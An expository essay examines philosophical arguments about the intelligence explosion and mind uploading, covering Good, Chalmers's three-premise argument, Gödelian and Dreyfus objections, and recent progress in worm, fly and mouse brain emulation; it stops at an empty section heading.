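# Critiques of the Technological Singularity: What the Intelligence Explosion and Mind Uploading Assume About Minds

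## The intelligence explosion, mind uploading and what each assumes

The technological singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Many people who expect it also expect mind uploading, the transfer of a person's brain processes to a computer, so that people could live on among the machines and keep pace with them. One can accept either claim and reject the other, but both depend on views about what a mind is and what someone could do with one, such as copy or rewrite it. Much of the philosophical dispute is about those views.

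The classic argument for the intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Some later quotations leave out this condition, though Vinge keeps it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

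Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the idea of an intelligence explosion in a piece Good wrote in 1959, before his 1965 paper, and finds Alan Turing suggesting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip their makers. Much of the 1965 paper is about brains. Good believed that designing the machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he spent many pages on a theory of how groups of nerve cells embody memory and meaning.

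### Speed and intelligence

A separate argument, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985, predicts an explosion of speed. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes this from an explosion of intelligence. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out unlimited doublings, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to work anywhere near the physical limit on speed. The four-year total also assumes that only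 thinking takes time, whereas a chip factory might take a year to build however fast its designers think.

A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Vinge, for example, doubts that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Together, the two explosions would compound. If each doubling of speed also made the designers 10% more intelligent, ten generations would take just under four years and leave designers about a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. This assumes a scale of intelligence on which "10% more intelligent" is meaningful.

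Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and spread it further with a 1993 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. People have since used the term loosely. Some mean any acceleration of technology that makes the future unpredictable, and a few mean a literal point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers uses it only for the process that Good described, with or without a speed explosion.

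### An argument in three premises

Academic philosophers had mostly left the subject alone. Chalmers wanted to put it in a form that would oblige anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which step fails. He begins with three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above that human as that human is above a mouse. The premises then run:

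1. Equivalence: before long, there will be AI.
2. Extension: soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Amplification: soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

If all three hold, superintelligence follows. Each carries the rider "absent defeaters", a term that needs its own explanation below.

Chalmers bases the equivalence premise partly on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He also argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a difficulty for this second argument in 2012. The evolution of intelligence may have taken extraordinary luck, and since only intelligent creatures can ask how hard it was, they can infer little from the fact that it happened on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom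 went on to defend a version of the evolutionary argument, but Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction has always produced human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because couples cannot have cleverer children by getting better at it. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because programmers can usually improve a program or learning algorithm once they have it. Brain emulation resembles reproduction in that a more exact copy of an ordinary brain still produces an ordinary mind. So the method that best supports the equivalence premise does not establish the extension premise on its own. Chalmers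 accepts this and replies that emulated brains on fast hardware, or the knowledge gained from making them, would help people find an extendible method.

The amplification premise is a precise version of Good's argument. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ system and its creator. If every system in the line can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, then intelligence rises by at least δ at each step and eventually reaches AI++, assuming a scale on which a finite number of such steps covers the distance. The condition that every system can do this depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument.

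Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The people who had popularized the idea expected faster progress. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 1996 article that he later marked as obsolete, named 2021. Both dates have passed. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from hardware because he thought the main bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but that it was more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

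A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a legal ban and a general loss of interest in the project. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, with people or machines choosing to stop. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him present the argument in New York, wrote a scathing account for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He complained that allowing for defeaters reduces the argument to the claim that something is true unless something else proves it false.

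The complaint would be fair if Chalmers counted anything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, but his 2010 paper rules that reading out. If intelligence has a ceiling a little above the human level, or if each generation of machines gains less than the one before, the argument is wrong even though no defeater has intervened. The distinction is not always sharp, and Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a reason the argument is wrong. Pigliucci also objected that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++. That may have been true of the talk, but the paper defines all three.

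### Intelligence as behaviour

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that even a successful emulation of a human brain might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he frames the argument for an intelligence explosion so that it does not depend on who is right. He stipulates that "intelligence" in the argument refers only to behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. A system whose outputs include better chip designs and new weapons will transform the world whether or not it has any experiences. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) take the same view, and cite chess programs as machines that already pursue a goal effectively without being conscious.

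Chalmers's definition differs significantly from the popular version. Vinge wrote of computers that "wake up", and he thought there might never be a singularity if Searle's critique was sound. On Chalmers's definition, the explosion could happen even if Searle were entirely right and none of the machines were conscious.

The stipulation answers only objections that grant that a machine could produce the behaviour, so it leaves open the objection that no machine could. It also doesn't support uploading, because people who upload themselves want to go on having experiences, and a machine that talks as they did and has their memories but feels nothing would not give them that.

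### The 2012 symposium

The widest exchange on the argument took place in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's paper. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on the plan for it at the closing party of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. The commentaries filled two special issues, and contributors included philosophers, AI researchers, a neuroscientist, an economist and a physicist.

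Chalmers counted 26 commentaries. About four were wholly in favour, meaning that their writers thought a singularity likely: those by Marcus Hutter, Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Frank Tipler. Another eleven or so leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven wholly sceptical. These groups total 25 because they leave out Richard Brown's piece, which is on consciousness. The count doesn't measure expert opinion, since the writers had either accepted an invitation or submitted a paper unasked, and people who think a subject is empty seldom do either.

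Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, Chalmers credits only three with engaging his arguments in detail: the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. Chalmers was judging his own critics, and the editor, Awret, read some of the others more generously. According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denies two steps of the emulation argument, and the AI researcher Igor Aleksander attacks the amplification premise, arguing that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design.

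Greenfield, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn also objected that intelligence is more than information processing. Chalmers replied that he had never equated the two, and that a reader who thinks intelligence is really understanding can substitute "understanding" throughout and find the premises about as plausible as before. This is a reasonable reply, but the critics can still argue that engineers will be unable to build a system that understands.

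### Moving a mind to a computer

Chalmers discusses uploading when he considers the place of humans in a world with AI++. He sees four possibilities: extinction, isolation from the machines, life beside them as inferiors, and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He prefers integration, but brains are slow, so people who wanted to match the machines would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually.

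Chalmers distinguishes several ways of uploading a mind. In destructive uploading, which many expect to be feasible first, technicians freeze a brain, work through it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model of neural behaviour. Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece. A tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour, takes its place and moves on to the next, until no original neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading leaves the brain intact, but would need a scanner that could record the workings of individual synapses from outside, and in 2010 Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon. In reconstructive uploading, a superintelligence might rebuild someone long dead from records such as brain scans, videos, letters and the testimony of friends. An operator could run a copy at once or store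 the scan for years.

The objections a critic can raise depend on the method of uploading. Nondestructive uploading leaves two candidates for being the original person, the one who got up from the scanner and the one in the computer. Gradual uploading never produces two candidates, and it has no obvious moment at which the original person stops existing and a copy begins.

All these procedures assume computationalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of carrying out the right computation. A child with a pencil, a clerk with chalk and a program that follows the schoolbook steps all do the same long division, even though they use different materials. If computationalism is true, thinking doesn't depend on a particular material either, and neurons are just one medium for it.

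Chalmers uses a more demanding notion, the functional isomorph. Two systems are functional isomorphs if their parts correspond one to one and each part has the same inputs, outputs and effects as its counterpart, whatever the parts are made of. A bicycle with a plastic chain, cogs and pedals is a functional isomorph of one with steel parts if the plastic parts push and pull one another in the same way. A motor scooter is not a functional isomorph of either bicycle, even if it can reach the same places, because its internal parts do not correspond to theirs.

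The intelligence explosion depends only on a machine's outputs, so the machine need not work the way a brain does. By contrast, Chalmers's argument that an upload would be conscious concerns functional isomorphs, and he says openly that he assumes they are possible. If neurons do something that no computation can reproduce, then no program can be a functional isomorph of a brain.

### Which claim needs which assumption

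Taken together, the two claims draw on seven assumptions about minds, and they do not draw on them equally.

| Assumption | Does the intelligence explosion need it? | Does uploading need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can reproduce brains | No, though it is the main support for the equivalence premise | Yes |
| Intelligence is comparable across systems, and more of it leads to more still | Yes | No, unless the upload is to catch up with AI++ |
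| A mind can rewrite itself | Only if systems improve themselves instead of building successors | Only for enhancement afterwards |
| Intelligence can do without a living body | Yes, beyond any early stage that relies on enhanced brains | Yes |
| Organization suffices for consciousness | No | Yes |
| A copied pattern preserves the person | No | Yes |
| Minds can join together | Only on some routes | Only for merging with other minds |

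The living body matters less than it may seem to, because Chalmers allows that engineers could give an AI a robot body and intelligent company if it needed them. The joining of minds comes from Vinge, who thought that large computer networks, together with their users, might become a superhumanly intelligent entity. Good's argument does not depend on that idea. The assumption about copied patterns matters most for destructive and reconstructive uploading, where no part of the original brain carries over.

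Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose both argued that no computational machine can emulate human thinking. An intelligence explosion could still happen if they are right. Chalmers points out that nothing in the singularity idea requires an AI to be a computer. Penrose believes that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he still regards it as a mechanical system, and engineers might learn to build those processes into an artificial one. The explosion would then have to happen without the convenience of ordinary computers, and people could not upload their minds to such computers at all. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, by contrast, would prevent the explosion but not uploading.

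## Whether a brain can be reproduced by a computer

Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI is that engineers could copy a system that is already intelligent, the human brain. Chalmers sets out this emulation argument in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers argues that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. His first premise is that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ of the body seems to fit that description, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. His second premise is that we will be able to emulate this machine before long. He supports it by claiming that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes,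 so it can simulate any machine by simulating the particles in it. The third premise, that such an emulation would be AI, is nearly true by definition because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

The claim about physics is not enough to support the second premise. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and nobody plans to simulate them one by one. An emulation built "before long" will have to use a coarser description, such as a list of neurons, their connections and the strengths of those connections. Whether such a description leaves out anything that matters is an empirical question that researchers have only begun to answer.

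Critics reject different premises. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people surpass any machine, which contradicts the first premise. Dreyfus and Penrose reject the second, and Searle and Block reject the third.

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection comes from a strong form of dualism, which holds that nonphysical processes help drive the brain. He has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this stronger version. He adds that even if such processes exist, engineers might be able to emulate or create them. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

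### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose both appeal to a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them, rules so explicit that a computer could apply them. The system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that includes elementary arithmetic, a statement G(F) that is true but that F does not yield. In effect, G(F) is the statement that F contains no derivation of G(F). The argument against machines then runs as follows:

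1. Suppose a computer program could reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning about arithmetic. Then some formal system F yields exactly the arithmetical statements that she can establish.
2. Her reasoning is sound, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, G(F) is true but F does not yield it.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning, so she can establish that G(F) is true.
5. She can therefore establish a statement that F does not yield, which contradicts line 1.

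If every line holds, no program can reproduce her reasoning, and no computer can emulate her brain.

The usual objection is to line 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and that conditional can be proved within F itself. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. But Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if F captures everything she can establish, she cannot establish that F is consistent. Line 4 is then false, the contradiction disappears, and she is in the same position as the program.

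She may not be able to learn that F is consistent in some other way either, because F would have to cover everything her brain could ever lead her to accept about arithmetic, and she may have no idea which system that is. Feeling certain is not much of a guide. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms of his own system for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. Defenders of the argument can reply that mathematicians correct such mistakes, and that they have in mind an ideal mathematician who accepts only what she has proved beyond doubt. That mathematician would still need to know that her standards of proof never lead her to accept a falsehood.

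In 1994 Penrose offered a version of the argument that doesn't require the mathematician to inspect F. She supposes that she is F. She knows that her own methods prove only truths, so if she is F, then F proves only truths. So does F′, the system formed by adding "I am F" to F. She concludes that G(F′) is true. But F′ was meant to yield everything she could conclude from the supposition, and by Gödel's theorem it does not yield G(F′). Penrose infers that she is not F, whatever F may be.

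Chalmers holds that Gödelian arguments fail, and refers readers to *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, his 1995 article on Penrose's book. Penrose derives a contradiction from the supposition that a mathematician is a computer. Chalmers traces the contradiction to a different assumption, that she knows her own methods to be sound, which causes trouble whether or not she is a computer. Let S be the sentence "The mathematician will never establish S". If she established S, it would be false. Since she knows that her methods never establish falsehoods, she can conclude that she will never establish S. But this is what S states, so she has now established it. This contradiction arises without any reference to a program or a formal system, so Penrose cannot blame his on the supposition that she is a computer. Her methods may be sound, but she cannot know this with the kind of certainty his argument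 needs.

A critic might naturally say that they see no way to repair line 4 that avoids this difficulty. This criticism removes one reason for thinking that brains exceed computers, but it gives no reason to think that a computer can do whatever a brain does.

### Thinking without rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus objected to the AI of his time, which consisted largely of programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. He argued that people mostly exercise everyday skills without following such rules. An experienced driver brakes for a child at the kerb without consulting a rule about speeds and distances, and would struggle to write one down.

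Even if this is right about drivers, a computer might still be able to emulate a driver's brain. Rules that a person follows are different from rules that describe the person's parts. A thunderstorm follows no instructions, yet a weather program can simulate one by calculating pressures and temperatures. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus leaves room for this by allowing that the brain may rely on "subsymbolic" processes, such as those in connectionist networks, where many simple units pass one another signals of adjustable strength. A computer running such a network follows rules for adding and multiplying numbers but needs no rule about braking.

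Ordinary computers can run connectionist networks. So if human skill depends on a process of that sort, Dreyfus's point doesn't undermine the intelligence explosion or uploading, at least as far as computability goes.

### Classes of computing power

Bringsjord's objection draws on the theory of computation, which sorts machines by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. All ordinary computers belong to the class of Turing machines. Mathematicians can define more powerful machines, such as one that correctly decides, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this, and nobody has built a machine that can.

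As Chalmers reports it, Bringsjord's main argument is that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. Chalmers answers that AI++ need not be super-Turing. If people are Turing-level systems, then so are mice and apes, and the same class contains both ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it. A reader might find this answer decisive, because it is hard to see how Bringsjord could show that being far more intelligent than a human requires solving problems that no ordinary computer can solve.

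Chalmers also disputes the claim about creation, arguing that the mathematics limits only what a program can produce from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. Suppose nature contains a process that no computer can reproduce. A Turing-level program in charge of a laboratory might discover the process and direct robots to build a device that uses it. The device would do something no computer can reproduce, even though all the program's outputs were computable.

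Bringsjord's secondary argument is that AI will not even reach the human level, because humans are super-Turing and AI can only be Turing-level. Chalmers finds no support in Bringsjord's commentary for the claim that humans are super-Turing. Bringsjord has defended that claim elsewhere with Gödelian arguments, which face the problem about consistency. If humans are both natural and super-Turing, then some natural process makes them so, and Chalmers sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use it too.

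### An AI that is not a computer

That last answer, that an artificial intelligence does not have to be a computational system, is also Chalmers's main reply to Lucas and Penrose. It succeeds as a defence of the intelligence explosion, but it weakens the emulation argument. Much of that argument's appeal is that engineers could copy the brain without first discovering how it thinks. If the brain depends on a noncomputable process, they would have to find that process, learn to control it and manufacture devices that use it. Chalmers allows centuries for this, but the steady improvement of computers would no longer be evidence that it will happen.

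Later stages of the explosion would also lose some support. Programmers can copy a program exactly, run it on a faster chip and change one line to see what happens. Nobody knows whether they could do the same with a device based on physics that has yet to be described. The two-year doublings assumed in the speed explosion come from the history of ordinary computers, so they might not apply to such a device.

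Uploading is in a worse position because it moves a mind to a computer. Chalmers assumes that a program could be a functional isomorph of a brain so that he can ask whether it would be conscious. That is a fair way to isolate the question about consciousness, but it doesn't show that a computer could reproduce a brain. Replacing neurons with artificial devices that are not computers might still produce a functional isomorph, but it would not produce a file that someone could store, transmit or run on a faster machine.

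The best case for the assumption comes from physics. Scientists have equations that describe how electrical signals arise in neurons, and computers solve them routinely. Penrose does not claim that the established laws of physics are beyond computation. He looks to a future theory that would explain how quantum events give rise to the ordinary world. That theory may turn out to be beyond computation, as he hopes, but at present only defenders of uploading can point to known physics.

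### Complexity, change and noise

Other critics object on the grounds of the brain's complexity rather than its computability. Plotnitsky suggests that the brain may be too complex to emulate in any reasonable time. Chalmers replies with a deliberately slow timetable. He thinks it more than likely that by the end of this century people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and one more for the body and its environment. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They are enough for an argument whose first premise allows centuries, though the timetable would be too slow for people today who hope to be uploaded themselves.

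Greenfield worries that because neurons adapt to new situations, a model of how a neuron behaves today may be wrong about how it behaves next month. Chalmers accepts that an emulation must reproduce this adaptation and all the chemistry behind it, but he regards the extra detail as a difference in degree. He is right in principle, since a program can include rules for changing its own connections. In practice, though, a scan made at one moment records a connection's present strength but not the rule by which experience would change it. An upload with the right strengths but the wrong rules might wake up as the person, then learn, forget and get used to things differently than the person would have.

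Plotnitsky also suggests that making an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe from the beginning. Chalmers answers that uploading does not require an exact copy. A simulation only has to match the essential components of the cognitive system, and their relations to one another, to within roughly the range of background noise or other ordinary fluctuations. The upload would then do what the person might have done in a similar situation, even if not exactly what the person would have done.

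This standard removes some common objections. A digital computer stores numbers with limited precision, while the voltage across a neuron's membrane can vary continuously. If the rounding errors are smaller than the random jitter in the voltage, they should matter no more than the jitter does. Small errors may grow until the upload and the original behave quite differently, but two runs of the same noisy brain from the same starting point would also drift apart. So it makes sense to compare the range of things the upload and the original are each likely to do.

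A model can still misrepresent a circuit when the error in each component is smaller than the brain's own noise. Suppose that the strength of each synapse, the junction between two neurons, varies randomly by 5% from moment to moment, and that a model makes every synapse 3% too strong. Each error is within the normal range. But when a neuron adds up thousands of inputs, the random variations partly cancel, while the model's errors accumulate because they are all in the same direction. The model's errors therefore have to be within the noise for whole circuits too. Meeting this standard would not resolve Penrose's objection. He thinks that a noncomputable process affects what people can understand, and an effect that large would not be hidden by noise.

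### From brain tissue to a running program

Aleksander thinks that designing a superhuman mind would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding. Work on small animals suggests that emulation takes more understanding than Chalmers implies, because researchers have to decide which details of a brain to record and infer those they cannot measure.

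*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) surveys brain emulation research seventeen years after Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it. The report defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that there was none. The example raises a difficulty for reconstructive uploading, because letters and videos contain far less information than the brain that produced them.

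To emulate a brain, researchers first record what the neurons of a living animal do, usually with fluorescent indicators that light up when calcium enters an active cell. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Calcium imaging typically takes 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to catch many individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal.

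Each later step loses something further:

- **Preserving.** Technicians fix the brain chemically, which kills the tissue. They keep its structure but can make no more recordings, and preparation can distort the shapes of cells.
- **Scanning.** They cut the brain into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each with an electron microscope. The images show synapses, but they reveal little about which chemical a synapse uses, which receptors receive it or which ion channels a neuron has. They often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells.
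- **Reconstructing.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. The product is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Any errors that remain add false connections or remove real ones.
- **Modelling.** Programmers turn the map into equations. They must supply numbers that the map lacks, such as how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires.
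- **Running.** The model needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, or its neurons will receive no normal input and its outputs will move nothing.

A newer technique, expansion microscopy, may reduce the information lost in scanning. Researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and attach labels that identify particular molecules. No one has yet used the technique to map a whole brain in this detail.

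### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count, though Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. John White and his colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Their map combined several animals, including a larva and a male, but researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms.

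Forty years after the first map of the worm's nervous system, no one has written a program that does everything a worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its programmers had electrical measurements for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels and inferred other values from related channels in other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot sense its own movements.

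BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates a worm's brain, body and environment with feedback between them. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag and responds to chemicals. The model includes 136 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked single-neuron models against electrical recordings for five representative neurons, and set the parameters of the others by grouping them by function. They then adjusted the connections until the network reproduced activity seen in real worms, so the close match between the two is partly a result of fitting.

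Progress has been slow partly because the connectome leaves out much of the signalling between neurons. Francesco Randi and his colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, because neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that carry such signals over seconds or hours. None of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them.

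Quilee Simeon and his colleagues tried to predict worms' neural activity without using the wiring between neurons. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even that would be a simulation in the strict sense, because the method does not require the network to work as a worm's brain does.

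Worms also show that the noise standard is ambiguous. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to 40 or 50% of their synaptic connections. A model that fell within that range would pass as a worm, but nobody could tell which worm it was. This would be good enough for the emulation argument, because human-level AI could be modelled on any normal human brain. But an upload has to reproduce one particular brain, so its errors must be small compared with the differences between people's brains, which probably contain much of a person's memory and character.

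### The fly

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging for emulation. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and checking it took about 33 person-years. Another team has since mapped the whole central nervous system of a male, which has about 166,000 neurons.

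Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues built a model of the female fly's brain with more than 127,400 neurons. The model neurons are very simple. Each adds up its inputs into a total that fades over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The team took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the connectome, and used predictions about neurotransmitters to determine whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They fitted only one number, a strength that they applied to every synapse. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the proboscis fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

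The team then compared the model with experiments on living flies, mostly on feeding and antenna grooming. In some they recorded neurons, and in others they silenced or activated them to see what the fly did. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. This is impressive for a model with one free parameter, and it suggests that wiring carries much of the information about what a circuit does. Work on zebrafish supports this. A simple model of about 3,000 neurons, based on the wiring of one fish, correctly predicted how groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position.

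The fly model leaves out much of a real fly's biology. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas real neurons also fire spontaneously. It has no body and no gap junctions, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation, although in a real brain they also change how other neurons respond. The 164 predictions concern a few well-studied circuits, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how much of the fly the model captures.

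Other teams have simulated an animal's body but left out most of its brain. Roman Vaxenburg and his colleagues made a virtual fly with 67 body segments and realistic physics, which walks, flies and makes rapid turns. They trained an artificial neural network to control it by copying the paths of real flies. The movements look realistic because the training rewarded realistic movement, so they are not evidence about the fly's own wiring.

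Someone could combine a brain model like Shiu's with a body like this one, produce a striking video, and call the result an uploaded fly. The comparison below shows what to look for in such a claim.

| Model | Taken from the animal | Supplied by the modellers | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | Wiring and a few ion channels | Many ion-channel values, inferred from other species | Crawling, neural activity |
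| BAAIWorm | Wiring, cell shapes, electrical recordings from five neurons | Connection properties, tuned to match observed activity | Neural activity, zigzag movement |
| Shiu's fly brain | Wiring of over 127,400 neurons, predicted neurotransmitters | One strength for all synapses, silence at rest | 164 predictions, mostly on feeding and grooming |
| Vaxenburg's fly body | Body shape, recorded movements | The entire controller | Walking and flight paths |

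A brain model also needs a link to a body, and whoever writes that link decides how the firing of certain neurons moves a leg. If the link includes a trained controller, most of the walking may come from the controller rather than the brain model.

### Mice and people

In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million software-detected synapses, and people have so far checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest comparable map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified in it.

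The cost of human proofreading has been the main obstacle to mapping a whole mouse brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer software has brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. Storage would still be difficult, since a mouse brain would require about an exabyte (a million terabytes) and a human brain more than two thousand times that.

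Computing power is less of a problem than one might expect. Simulating every neuron in a mouse brain with simple models would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single modern chip can manage that, but the simulation would need several times as much memory as the chip has. Researchers have run simulated networks close to the size of a human brain, but they had to make up most of the connections, so these runs tested the hardware and did not emulate any particular person's brain.

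Recording neural activity may be the hardest problem in large brains. A microscope can take years to scan dead tissue, but activity must be recorded while the brain is alive, and physical limits make it unlikely that anyone will soon record every neuron in a mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. This might work well for a generic human brain, but an upload of a particular person would depend on values never measured in that person, and a rule that is right on average could still be wrong for that person.

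Expectations are still high. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. One of the report's authors works at that institute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom an estimate of about a 50% chance by 2064, with the caveat that the date depends on which features of neurons prove essential. Earlier projects give some reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and in 2013 the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals, with about €1 billion over a decade. A companion guide to the 2025 survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report* (2025), says Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than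 expected.

### What success or failure would show

Existing digital models of the worm omit neuropeptides and use guesses for most of the electrical properties of its cells, so their failures have an ordinary explanation and should not be treated as evidence for Penrose. In 2023, Gal Haspel and his colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron in the worm until researchers know how each responds to its inputs. A model built on such data would provide a better test, because if it still failed, fewer ordinary explanations would remain.

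Failed attempts to emulate a neuron could not prove that it does something noncomputable, because some program can match any finite record of its inputs and outputs, if only by looking up the recorded answers. The case for noncomputability would have to come from a physical theory that implied it and had passed other tests. Failed emulations could at most encourage people to look for such a theory.

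A successful emulation of a worm would be more informative. If a model built from measurements of one worm matched that worm's behaviour in new situations, to within the worm's own variability, then everything the worm's neurons contribute to that behaviour would be computable to the precision that uploading requires. That would be strong evidence against the idea that living neurons as such do something beyond computation. Penrose could still reply that his argument concerns human understanding, which a worm lacks.

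## Whether greater intelligence leads to still greater intelligence

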